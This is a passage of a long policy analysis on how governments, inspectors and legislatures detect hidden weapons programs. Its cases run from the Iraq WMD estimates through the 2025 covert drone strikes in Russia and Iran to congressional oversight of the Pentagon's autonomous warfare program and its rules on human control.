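The US Congress asked for the October estimate before voting on whether to authorize war. The CIA published an unclassified version a week before the vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that this public version left out many of the qualifications and disagreements in the classified one. Members could read the full document in a secure room, but few did. Members who relied on the public version therefore knew less than the analysts about how weak the evidence was.

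Accounts differ on whether political pressure shaped the analysis. The WMD Commission found no evidence that it did, and blamed thin intelligence and poor analysis. Prados (2008), a historian at the National Security Archive, argued that the agencies had given in to the administration. He pointed out that a draft of the public paper existed in July 2002, before Congress had insisted on the estimate that the paper supposedly summarized. This suggests that officials were preparing a public case before the formal analysis. But American agencies had suspected since the early 1990s that Iraq wanted to rebuild the program, so pressure in 2002 cannot be the whole explanation. British intelligence reached similar conclusions about chemical and biological weapons, although the British government conceded in its public dossier that it had no definitive intelligence linking the aluminum to a nuclear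 program.

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. By late January the IAEA had made 139 inspections at about 106 places, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief Un Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's head, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. He said they should be able to give "credible assurance" within a few months if Iraq cooperated (UN News, *IAEA chief*, 2003).

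On 7 March ElBaradei went further, reporting no plausible indication of a revived program, according to the United Nations record. He found no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, or that it had tried to import tubes for centrifuges. He also reported that documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger, used as part of the case against Iraq, were not authentic. The Iraq Inquiry notes that he added that Iraq had still broken UN sanctions by trying to buy the tubes, so it did have something to conceal about them.

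UNMOVIC, the body that had replaced UNSCOM, was less certain about chemical and biological weapons. According to Scoop, by the end of February it had carried out more than 550 unannounced inspections at about 350 sites, nearly always with prompt access, and had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew about them in advance. Its head, Hans Blix, still listed large quantities of old weapons that Iraq could not account for, but he warned against assuming that they existed.

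The invasion began on 20 March. The CIA recruited Kay, who had found the nuclear documents in 1991, to lead the search for weapons afterward. He resigned in January 2004 and told the Senate that nearly everyone, including himself, had been wrong. Duelfer's final report concluded that Saddam had ended the nuclear program in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined since. The search did find signs that Saddam still wanted a program, including evidence that he had tried to keep his scientists together. Former officials assumed that he would resume the work once sanctions ended, and two scientists had kept documents and equipment from the old enrichment program.

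### Why Iraq acted as if it had something to hide

The best-known explanation for why Saddam obstructed inspectors and endured sanctions, despite having no weapons of mass destruction, is that he wanted Iran to believe he might still have them. After his capture, he told an American interrogator that he had feared an Iranian attack, and an Iraqi general described a policy of "deterrence by doubt".

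Helfont (2023), in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, argues that the evidence is poor that Saddam tried to deter Iran by deliberately creating doubt about whether Iraq had banned weapons. Scholars have found no such policy in millions of pages of captured Iraqi records, and the general who had described one later withdrew his claim. Iraq had told the world for years that it had no banned weapons, and in the late 1990s Saddam said the same to his own senior officials in private: "We have nothing; not even one screw." Fear of Iran may still have made him less eager to remove all doubt.

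Helfont gives more weight to Saddam's fear of a coup. In 1991 Saddam had assigned the hiding of weapons to the Special Security Organization, which also protected him from his own officers. When inspectors later demanded to know how the hiding had worked, they were asking him to expose that agency. American intelligence had penetrated the inspections, and the United States had already backed one attempt to overthrow him, so even a government with no banned weapons would have had reason to refuse in his position.

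Confession also brought Iraq little benefit. Braut-Hegghammer explains in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that further denials kept sanctions in place, but revelations made their removal less likely. Each admission proved that earlier declarations had been false. After Kamel's defection, Iraq disclosed more than ever before, and foreign governments mostly concluded that it must be hiding still more. The CIA later judged in its own review, quoted in PJ Media's *We Didn't Know Nothing* (2012), that Iraq's statements had become mostly truthful by late 1995.

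Even Iraq's efforts to comply with inspections could look like concealment. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell played the Security Council an intercepted conversation, which he presented as evidence of concealment, in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" wherever they appeared. A later Pentagon study, described in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Details Hussein's Pre-Invasion Efforts*, found that Powell had misunderstood the order, which was meant to clear away traces of the old program so that inspectors would not mistake them for a current one.

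### Evidence of hiding and evidence of a weapon

In 1991, Iraq's attempts at concealment helped inspectors work out where to look. They followed up on the rush to empty the building at Tarmiya and the movements of the trucks, and obtained magnets, photographs and bomb designs. In 2002, analysts treated similar behavior as a finding rather than a lead. They had suspicious purchases, intercepted orders and Iraq's long record of lying, but nothing comparable to the magnets.

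The difference can be put in terms of probability. An overseer who starts with some estimate of the odds that a weapon exists should revise it like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if there is a weapon ÷ chance of it if there is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that a government with a secret weapons program would obstruct inspectors nine times in ten, and that a government with no program but other secrets would do so six times in ten. Obstruction multiplies the odds of a program by only 1.5, which raises a 50 percent probability to 60 percent. If inspectors then search in a way that has an 80 percent chance of finding a program, and they find nothing, the probability falls to about 23 percent. Analysts who treat the empty sites as proof of clever hiding never make that second adjustment.

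How much a failed search should lower suspicion depends on what inspectors are looking for. Making material for a nuclear bomb takes large plants, a lot of power and uranium that leaves traces, so after a few months ElBaradei's findings were strong evidence that Iraq had no active nuclear program. A small stock of bacteria could fit in a refrigerator, so Blix was right to be more cautious about biological weapons. A weapon that differs from a lawful one only in its software would be even harder to rule out.

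An overseer also needs to ask what else the government might be hiding. Iraq was concealing illegal purchases, past cheating and the methods of Saddam's bodyguard, any of which could explain a locked door or a false answer. It helps to record evidence of hiding separately from direct evidence of a weapon, and to check whether several reports come from one source. The WMD Commission found that almost all the American information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Analysts accepted his story partly because it matched what they already believed.

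Iraq's record justified intrusive inspections in 2002, and the threat of force probably helped get the inspectors back in. By March 2003 they had the access they had lacked for four years, and ElBaradei was asking for a few more months to use it. An overseer does not have to trust a government that has lied, but a government that has destroyed its weapons needs some way to prove it and some benefit from doing so, or it will have little reason to cooperate.

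## Drone forces assembled in secret inside Russia and Iran, 2025

The weapons that Ukraine and Israel hid inside Russia and Iran in 2025 were small enough to fit in a garden shed, whereas Iraq's main enrichment plant was too large to hide from satellites. Russia and Iran both have large security services that, unlike foreign intelligence services, can stop trucks and search buildings on their own territory, but neither country prevented the attack.

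### The strike on Russian air bases

On 1 June 2025, drones flew out of trucks parked near four Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers, some more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* lists 117 drones and more than a year and a half of preparation. Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the service, says in *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis* that the service delivered 150 drones to Russia. A fifth truck, bound for a base in the Amur region, caught fire on the way, which may explain part of the difference.

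The official account claims the attack destroyed 41 aircraft, but other estimates are much lower. Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) gives the American assessment, and Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Spiderweb’ operation damaged 40 Russian aircraft, destroying at least 10–13* (2025) gives a senior NATO official's. *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), by the defense intelligence company Janes, matches video of the attack to satellite images.

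| Source | Aircraft destroyed | Aircraft hit in total |
|---|---|---|
| Security Service of Ukraine | 41 | 41 |
| NATO official, in Meduza | At least 10 to 13 | 40 |
| American officials, in Reuters | About 10 | Up to 20 |
| Janes | 12 | 14 to 22 |

Russia's defense ministry gave no total. According to the German broadcaster DW, it said that several aircraft had caught fire in two regions and that its forces had repelled most of the attacks. Outside estimates of the number destroyed are fairly close to each other. Russia cannot easily replace even ten of these bombers, because production of the main types ended decades ago.

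Pilots flew most of the drones remotely. A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, summarized in Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, found that the pilots had trained for months and learned their targets only at the last minute. Janes concluded that the drones could follow preset routes and that pilots probably took over near the bases. Ukraine's security service said that some drones lost their signal and finished the attack using artificial intelligence, but they followed a planned route to a preselected target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research group, likewise wrote that month that similar drones could lock onto a target but still needed people to tell targets apart.

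### The drones inside Iran

Twelve days later, Israel attacked Iran. Agents of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, launched drones and missiles from inside Iran at air defenses and missile launchers. Within minutes, more than 200 Israeli aircraft began bombing over 100 targets, according to *Ungentlemanly Robots*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS.

Israel has not given an official number of drones. FDD's *Israel’s Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of ‘Operation Rising Lion’* (2025) and JNS's *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within* both report hundreds. The JNS article relies on the *Wall Street Journal*, and the FDD article may too.

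Accounts of the preparation time differ because they cover different activities. A former intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the Mossad and the military had laid the groundwork for at least three years, according to Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025). Israeli officials told ProPublica they had planned the attack itself for more than a year. FDD says agents spent months bringing in the parts.

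This operation needed many more people on site than Ukraine's. ProPublica describes 28 teams of four to six, or 112 to 168 people, recruited in Iran and neighboring countries. About 70 of them attacked on the first night. A senior Israeli official said the teams destroyed every anti-aircraft battery assigned to them, while Iranian media said they missed their targets and fled. Neither claim is easy to check, because the Israeli air force was also attacking the same air defenses that night.

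People also operated these drones, and footage released by the Mossad shows its fighters doing so (Shoval, 2025, *Mossad's explosive drone mission deep inside Iran*, *Israel Hayom*). Planners in Israel stayed in contact with the teams and could change their instructions. Israel did use artificial intelligence beforehand to sort through intelligence on the people and sites it might attack.

### What people could have noticed

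In Russia, the visible parts of the operation were a haulage company in Chelyabinsk, its rented offices and warehouses, five trucks, a few hired drivers and some wooden cabins. The premises were near the local office of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency, but the FSB had no reason to look at them.

The drivers saw nothing odd about the job either. Mediazona, an independent Russian news outlet, interviewed their families and colleagues for *Caught in the web* (2025). One trucker said he had hauled the same kind of cabin around the country for almost eight years. He said the cabins came sealed and no driver would take the walls apart to look inside. The wife of Mikhail Ryumin, one of the drivers, said his travel documents were in order. His employer had paid him about $600 a month to repair a used truck before the first trip, but it still broke down on the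 road. Ryumin complained that the truck was a wreck and that his boss would not bring money to fix it, which does not suggest espionage.

One driver found the drones before the attack. According to Forces News, he noticed that a cabin roof had shifted, looked inside and called his employer in shock. The employer, a Ukrainian agent, told him that the cabins were hunting shelters and the drones were for watching wildlife. The driver, who could not see the explosives, accepted the story and repaired the roof with the help of a local tractor driver.

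This was probably the FSB's best chance to stop the attack, but the agency never heard about it. Unlike most witnesses in the earlier cases, the driver had seen the weapons, but he did not know what they were for. Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological program, understood his own institute's work and deliberately went to a foreign government. The drivers in the Ukrainian operation had nothing comparable to report. Most of the other participants did not know its aim either, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news agency. The same report quotes Maliuk as saying that his service bribed Russian customs officials, so some cargo inspectors had a reason not to inspect.

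Less is known about what Iranians could have seen. Smuggling is common along Iran's borders, and ProPublica reports that the Mossad moved its equipment among both smuggled and lawful freight, sometimes with truck drivers who did not know what they were carrying. Iranian officials also apparently assumed that Israel would not attack while Iran was negotiating with the United States over its nuclear program. Israel attacked two days before the next round of talks.

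### What investigators found afterwards

The FSB traced the trucks quickly once it had them. On 2 June, the day after the attack, authorities in the Irkutsk region published a wanted notice for the man who reportedly owned them. He and his wife had already left for Kazakhstan. The company had left records, but before the attack they looked like any other small haulier's.

Neither the drivers nor the FSB had noticed the hidden drones. The FSB arrested four of the drivers, and the fifth died when his truck exploded. The four faced decades in prison on terrorism charges and were held for more than fifteen months. In September 2026 a Moscow court released them after prosecutors refused to approve the indictment, conceding there was too little evidence that the men were involved, according to Mediazona's *Free but not quite yet* (2026). The case is still open, and the men have to stay in Moscow.

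Iranian police began to report discoveries within days of the Israeli attack:

- **Rey, south of Tehran.** Police searched a house after reports of suspicious activity and found more than 200 kilograms of explosives, 33 launch platforms and drone parts, according to Shafaq News' *Iran busts Mossad cell* (2025). The New Arab's *Mossad's reach inside Iran exposed as Tehran arrests 28 alleged agents* (2025) adds that they found 23 drones.
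- **Isfahan.** Police found a workshop with equipment for making drones and arrested four people, according to IranWire's *IRAN ARREST 4, DISCOVER DRONE MANUFACTURING WORKSHOP* (2025).
- **Vehicles.** Police said that Iraq had helped them stop three vehicles carrying drones and explosives, according to The New Region's *Iran says Iraq helped uncover drone-carrying vehicle* (2025).
- **Tehran.** On 12 July, a month after the attack began, police raided yet another workshop, as TRT Balkan's *Iranian authorities raid drone workshop run by Israeli 'agents' in Tehran* (2025) reported.

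If these reports are accurate, the police could have found at least some of the evidence earlier. After 13 June they knew what to look for, and residents had a reason to report a strange workshop. But the police were also under pressure to show results after a humiliating failure, and some of their claims are hard to believe. The Fars news agency reported the seizure of more than 10,000 quadcopters from one network in Tehran, according to Shafaq News' *Iran foils Israeli spy cell* (2025). Israel reportedly used only hundreds of drones in the whole operation. According to New Lines Magazine, the Revolutionary Guards' search for spies caught "more than a few false positives". After missing a real threat, Iranian investigators may have been seeing threats that did not exist, as American analysts did over Iraq in 2002.

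The arrests did not end Israeli spying. In March 2026, during another campaign against Iran's leaders, Israeli officials told reporters that they had recruited insiders and broken into thousands of Iranian systems, including street cameras and payment platforms, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The targets also included equipment that Iran had installed to cut its citizens off from the internet. Russia has moved its bombers to other bases, according to *Ukraine’s Strikes Put Russia’s Strategic Bomber Fleet on the Run*, published by UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet. This makes the aircraft harder to reach but does not help the FSB find another drone workshop inside Russia.

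### Workshops and enrichment plants

Israel and its allies had found Iran's hidden nuclear plants years before Iran failed to find Israel's drones. ProPublica reports that the Mossad learned in 2000 that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant near Natanz. Its agents later walked around the site in shoes with soles that collected dust, and tests of the dust showed how far Iran was enriching its uranium. Iran buried a second plant, at Fordo, nearly 300 feet inside a mountain. American, British and Israeli intelligence services watched the traffic in and out, and President Barack Obama revealed the plant in 2009. Inspectors who visited found that Iran planned to install up to 3,000 centrifuges there.

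Foreign intelligence services can miss the early signs of a nuclear program. The Mossad knew about the travels of Abdul Qadeer Khan, the Pakistani engineer who supplied Iran's centrifuge designs, but did not at first understand what he was doing. However, an enrichment plant has to stay in one place for years, so a service that misses it many times can still find it before it has produced enough material for a bomb.

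Investigators had far less to find in the drone operations than in a nuclear program. South Africa's small nuclear program employed about a thousand people and cost about $200 million. Ukraine's drones reportedly cost about $2,000 each, so all 150 would have cost around $300,000, not counting the trucks, rent and wages. Two agents ran the work in Chelyabinsk. A drone workshop can fit in a house, as the one in Rey did, and most of its contents have ordinary uses. Small drones also have no equivalent of nuclear safeguards.

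### A single strike and a lasting force

Ukraine and Israel hid their drones from an enemy. Ukraine's president supervised the preparations himself, and Israel's prime minister ordered the attack on Iran. Their success is therefore weak evidence of whether a legislature would notice its own government building such a force.

A government working at home would have some advantages over a foreign service. It would control the police and customs, and if it already bought drones openly, as the United States does, it could use those purchases as cover. But Ukraine and Israel could do much of their work outside the reach of the target's police. Israel trained its teams for about five months, some of them in Israel on models of their targets. Ukraine's pilots trained outside Russia and never had to enter it. A government preparing to use drones against its own country would have to recruit and train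 people within reach of its own legislators, auditors and reporters, unless an ally let it do so abroad.

Both forces were also small, and they had to stay secret only until the first launch. By the next day a Russian news outlet had published the names of the four arrested drivers. Ukraine lost nothing from this, because its agents had left and the drones had already attacked. Israel's drones were there to open the way for its air force, which was not a secret.

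Controlling a country takes far more drones than Ukraine used on 1 June 2025. Russia launched more than 13 times as many at Ukraine on the night of 13 to 14 May 2026 (1,567, according to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy), and Ukraine kept fighting. Suppose a government wanted 1,000 small drones over its cities at all times, and each could fly for half an hour. It would need 48,000 flights a day. If it lost one drone in every 500 flights, it would have to replace 96 a day, or nearly 2,900 a month. Someone would have to keep making, delivering, charging and repairing them. Better automation would reduce the number of people involved but not the number of machines.

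This argument is weaker for a coup, which can succeed or fail within hours. A few dozen drones might kill a country's leaders, and the Russian and Iranian cases suggest that a security service could easily miss a force of that size. But killing leaders does not ensure control of the state. Israel killed many of Iran's senior commanders in the first days of the June 2025 war, yet Iran fired missiles back after a delay, and its government was still in power when the fighting stopped. People who seized power with a small hidden force would still need the existing army, police and officials to obey them, or enough machines to do without them.

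## The Pentagon's autonomous warfare program and Congress, 2023–2026

The US Department of Defense has announced its main drone program in speeches and openly asked Congress to fund it, whereas Ukraine and Israel hid their drones from the countries they planned to attack. No known source alleges that the US program hides a covert force. But because the weapons themselves are largely classified, the program is a good test of how much legislators can learn about a publicly acknowledged autonomous force.

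### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to field thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and other systems by August 2025. The systems were to be cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose many of them. Hicks said they would help overcome China's advantage in ships, missiles and forces. Officials drew the idea from Ukraine, which by some estimates was using as many as 10,000 cheap systems a month.

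The Pentagon released few details, citing operational security. Hicks said it would reveal more "at a time and place and manner of our choosing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). But officials confirmed several models, including Anduril's Altius-600, and the department chose seven companies to supply autonomy and control software.

Some members of Congress said they had difficulty getting information about Replicator, and asked for briefings on the weapons and how the armed forces would use them. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2026 that the department was apparently still providing these briefings. It warned that a lack of classified or unclassified information could raise doubts about how well the department had analyzed the initiative's costs and capabilities. The department has reason to classify details to keep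 them from China, but that does not explain why Congress would have trouble getting the classified information.

The program's early funding was modest. The Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other uses in fiscal 2023, secured another $200 million for fiscal 2024 and requested $500 million for fiscal 2025. The program missed its target, having fielded only hundreds of systems by the summer of 2025, according to a former defense official.

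### The group and the command

The Trump administration divided Replicator's work in 2025. A new task force took over the work on shooting down small drones, and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group absorbed most of the rest. The group develops and tests drones and the software that coordinates them. *Aviation Week*'s *Debrief* (Trimble) called the group "little known" even as the administration was seeking tens of billions of dollars for it.

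At an industry conference in 2026, Lieutenant General Steven Marks, who directs the group, declined to describe its programs. "Unfortunately, all of our systems are all classified," he said, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Truly concerns me’*. Under Replicator, officials had named some of the drones they were buying.

Marks did discuss one of his aims, to impose common standards, controls and training on the military's many drones. A special forces unit he had visited was using six to eight different systems, and he wanted it to settle on one or two. Common control software would make it easier to install an authorization check across a whole force, but it could also make the check easier to remove, because one change might affect thousands of drones.

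On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command led by a four-star officer. According to DefenseScoop's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), it would have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people. Hegseth set up a team, Project Agincourt, to prepare the command by 1 October 2027. He said the department would work with Congress on the necessary legislation.

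The team's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sent senior officials a one-page memo on 30 November. It set a 31 December deadline for discussing the command's powers with Congress. If Congress did not pass legislation, they wrote, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". DefenseScoop obtained the memo and published its main points two days later in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

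The sentence about delegation refers to powers that Hegseth already has. Vincent reports that creating the full command would require a law, but the sentence suggests that the department could put parts of the arrangement in place before Congress decides. Hegseth had already reorganized drone purchasing this way in the summer, when he created a new manager for unmanned systems by memo, as *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported.

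Congress may well agree to the command anyway. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee described its defense bill as permitting a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Arms Control Association read the bill as requiring one. Legislators who support the command would still lose some influence over its powers if the department had already assigned those powers.

### A request for $54.6 billion

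The group received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the administration asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. It sought nearly all of this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget bills by a simple majority.

| Money for the group | Amount |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026, received | $225.9 million |
| Fiscal 2027, requested in the annual budget | $1 billion |
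| Fiscal 2027, requested through reconciliation | $53.6 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, in the House Appropriations Committee's bill | $1 billion |

The figures for 2026 and the two requests come from Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, and the last figure is from the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The bill would give DARPA, the Pentagon's long-established research agency, $5.1 billion, less than a tenth of what the administration wanted for the group.

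Congress has not come close to providing that. The House committee approved its bill on 24 June by 34 votes to 27 (*Committee Approves FY27 Defense Appropriations Act*, 2026). None of the spending bills in Congress by August included any of the reconciliation money (Washington Technology, 2026, *How Congress Is reshaping the Pentagon’s FY27 spending plans*). Senate appropriators had doubted since at least June that another defense reconciliation bill would pass (Novelly, 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*).

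In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its annual bill, according to the committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. New munitions contracts and the Golden Dome missile defense system appear to account for about $50 billion of that. Even if the group received all the rest, it would get only about a third of the $53.6 billion.

Marks said he did not know how much money to expect and feared that the program would lose momentum. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the new command's start-up money also depended on the reconciliation bill. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reported that in June the Pentagon indicated it would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect drone spending if the bill failed.

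### How the two routes differ

The appropriations committees ordinarily examine the department's programs every year. They can change the amounts for individual programs, attach conditions, and reduce the next year's funding if they dislike the department's answers. A reconciliation bill, by contrast, provides money once, usually for broad purposes and for several years, and the department works out much of the detail afterwards.

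Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting budget chief, gave three reasons for using reconciliation. The department would have more freedom over when to commit the money, it wanted a one-time increase, and the technology was changing quickly. When Replicator's supporters had earlier asked for money not tied to one year, the Congressional Research Service noted that such flexibility could weaken Congress's power of the purse by reducing its control over annual spending.

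The administration also asked for all $54.6 billion as research and development money. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, a senior Pentagon planner, said the department was not choosing one design to buy "forever". It could use the money to develop new capabilities and buy some of each. This makes sense for drones, which can become obsolete within months, but it means legislators would be approving a way to choose weapons more than a list of weapons.

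The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to the split budget mainly for practical reasons. When Congress misses its deadline for the annual bills, it usually passes a stopgap law to keep existing programs going, but such laws do not extend reconciliation funding. The department had also committed only about half of its money from the 2025 reconciliation law in almost a year, which weakens the argument that reconciliation is faster.

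Neither route is secret, since Marks (2026) told the Senate Armed Services Committee in written testimony in March 2026 that the group was already using reconciliation money and streamlined buying procedures. Members of Congress know which organization would get the $54.6 billion, unlike most of those who voted for "expediting production" in 1944, but the public figures do not show which weapons it would buy.

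### Directive 3000.09

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The department made the policy sound stricter when it said, in a statement quoted by NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". An operator who launches an autonomous drone is in some sense in the loop, but does not necessarily approve each attack.

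Three officials conduct each stage of the directive's senior review. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both stages. The undersecretary for research and engineering joins them for the review before development, and the undersecretary for acquisition joins them for the review before the weapon enters service. Any of these officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

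On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the department to rewrite its directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. The order, as quoted by Senator Ruben Gallego's office, called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also said that AI systems should respect the chain of command. Because the directive is the department's own policy, the executive can change it without a vote in Congress.

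Congress has instead passed laws that require the department to report what it does under the directive:

| Defense policy act | What the defense committees must receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | A briefing on any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal 2025, passed in December 2024 | A list of lethal autonomous weapons that officials have approved, given a waiver or placed under review | Every year from the end of 2025 to the end of 2029 |
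| Fiscal 2026 | A notice of each waiver, with the reason, a description of the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The annual list must include the dates of approvals and waivers, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The 2026 act added a requirement that the annual report cover legal reviews, according to the legal database AGORA. Each waiver notice must be unclassified, though the department may add a classified annex, so committee members can read at least the basic facts without going to a secure room.

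Basumallik and colleagues point out that the department has to state how long it expects a waiver to last, but does not have to notify Congress if it extends the waiver. An "urgent" exception could therefore continue for years with little further scrutiny, and older waivers might not appear in the annual reports.

Another part of the 2026 act requires the department to assess its major AI systems by January 2028. The requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those used solely for research, development or testing. An experimental drone program controlled by a few dozen people could be exempt on both grounds. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the exclusions may leave out some of the most advanced and consequential systems.

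### The unfinished bill for fiscal 2027

Both chambers have proposed going further in the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026). Congress had not passed a final bill as of 3 September (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and advocates were still asking for changes in late October.

The Senate committee's text would put the directive's review process into law, require realistic testing and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. But Basumallik and colleagues found that the text did not directly address waivers, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still bypass the review.

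The House text leaves more to the department, which would have a year to update its policy. But the policy would have to include procedures for identifying the commanders or operators responsible for authorizing, supervising and stopping the use of force. That requirement is closer to an authorization check than the Senate's general standards are.

The House also wants the directive to cover software that recommends targets or helps plan attacks. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organization, called this a "big change" and said the department had used such software to plan strikes in the Iran war. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides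 when to strike. If that software runs on a server, an overseer who examines only the drone could miss it.

### Three people in a ten-person office

The Pentagon also needs staff to carry out new rules, but its Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts as of February, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported on 14 October 2026. By April, the department had yet to complete 29 of the 64 tasks in its responsible-AI plan. The findings appear in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

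The division's working council did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work, including guidance on generative AI, had taken priority. The division's vacancies left few people to turn the department's general principles into working procedures. The vacancies do not mean that autonomous weapons went unreviewed, because the division is not one of the offices that must approve a weapon under the directive.

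The Pentagon's independent testing office may matter more for weapons. The Senate committee's bill would require the office to check that autonomous systems work as expected in realistic conditions, but the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, as the Arms Control Association reported.

### The argument over secrecy and speed

The Pentagon has sound reasons for secrecy. An opponent who knows a drone's range and how it communicates can prepare defenses against it, and a cheap drone has few ways to survive once its weaknesses are known. The case for speed rests largely on Ukraine. Marks warned that an enemy could use a $100,000 drone to attack a $2 billion ship, and Hegseth said the lesson was to build a system that can adapt quickly.

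Replicator's slow progress supports this case. Bill Greenwalt, a military analyst, told a House hearing in October 2023 that the normal buying system could not meet Replicator's schedule except in very limited circumstances. Hegseth went further in his January 2026 AI strategy, accepting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted by Basumallik and colleagues). Alignment here means how reliably an AI system does what its users intend.

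Critics worry most about testing and human control. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on 12 June that a hurried rewrite of the directive could endanger American troops and allies (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, asked Congress to ensure that members of the armed forces make the final decision to use lethal autonomous weapons. In October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* similarly called for limits in the 2027 bill.

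In January, Hegseth instructed the department to require AI companies to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon took unprecedented coercive action against the company in February and March. The dispute revealed more about the department's intentions than most official statements had. It showed that the department did not want suppliers to impose their own limits on autonomous weapons, but not that it was building any particular weapon. The public had also learned of a military program in 1926 partly because a contractor, Junkers, fell out with the ministry.

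The need for speed justifies flexible contracts better than it justifies telling Congress less. The department could buy a new drone every month and still tell the defense committees, in a classified annex, what each one can do without human approval. Such a report would take some officials' time but would not give China the design. The case against detailed legal limits is stronger, because they could become outdated. Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former Air Force chief information officer, supports congressional oversight but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that it would be difficult to loosen restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves.

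### What Congress can learn about one drone

A defense committee member can ask the department in a closed hearing whether a particular drone carries an authorization check. The member can also see whether the drone is on the annual list and whether officials have waived its review. If the drone belongs to a special access program, the committees should have received notice before the program began. A committee that gets no satisfactory answer can try to withhold money, which is easier if the drone is in the annual budget.

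The annual list alone would not settle the question, because a weapon can pass the review without requiring anyone to approve each attack. A drone's absence from the list doesn't prove that it has such a check either, though a drone that always waits for an operator might properly be left off, since the directive generally exempts weapons with no mode in which they select and attack targets by themselves.

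Suppose a later software update let that drone attack without waiting for approval. Under the directive, the department should then send it for review, and Congress should see it on the next annual list or in a waiver notice. But officials would first have to recognize that the change needed review, and then report it. If they did not, committee members would still have the earlier answer, which was true when given, that the drone waited for approval. They would learn it was out of date only if testers, operators or a supplier told them.

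Members outside the defense committees may not know which drones the group has, so they would find it harder even to ask questions. The House's proposal would at least require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorizing the use of force. A committee could then question those people, but it would still need evidence that the drones could not fire without their authorization.

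## What the cases share, and how often hidden programs have been found

The eight cases range in size from two agents and a few drivers in Russia to the 130,000 people of the Manhattan Project. The table counts a program as hidden until its decisive signal, the one that established what the program was.

| Program | People involved | Years hidden | What it hid, and from whom | First signal | Decisive signal | Response |
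|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German navy's secret fund, from 1923 | Unknown | About 4 | Existence of the fund and purpose of its companies, from the Reichstag and the Allies | A failing film company that stayed in business | A former director who talked to a reporter | The officer retired; the weapons work continued |
| Manhattan Project, from 1942 | 130,000 at its peak | About 3 | Existence and purpose, from most of Congress and foreign states | A huge unexplained plant | The announcement after Hiroshima | Hearings after the bomb's use |
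| F-117 stealth fighter, from 1978 | Unknown | 10 officially, about 5 in practice | Existence and design, from the public, most of Congress and the Soviet Union | Press leaks about stealth | The Pentagon's announcement | None; informed committees had funded it throughout |
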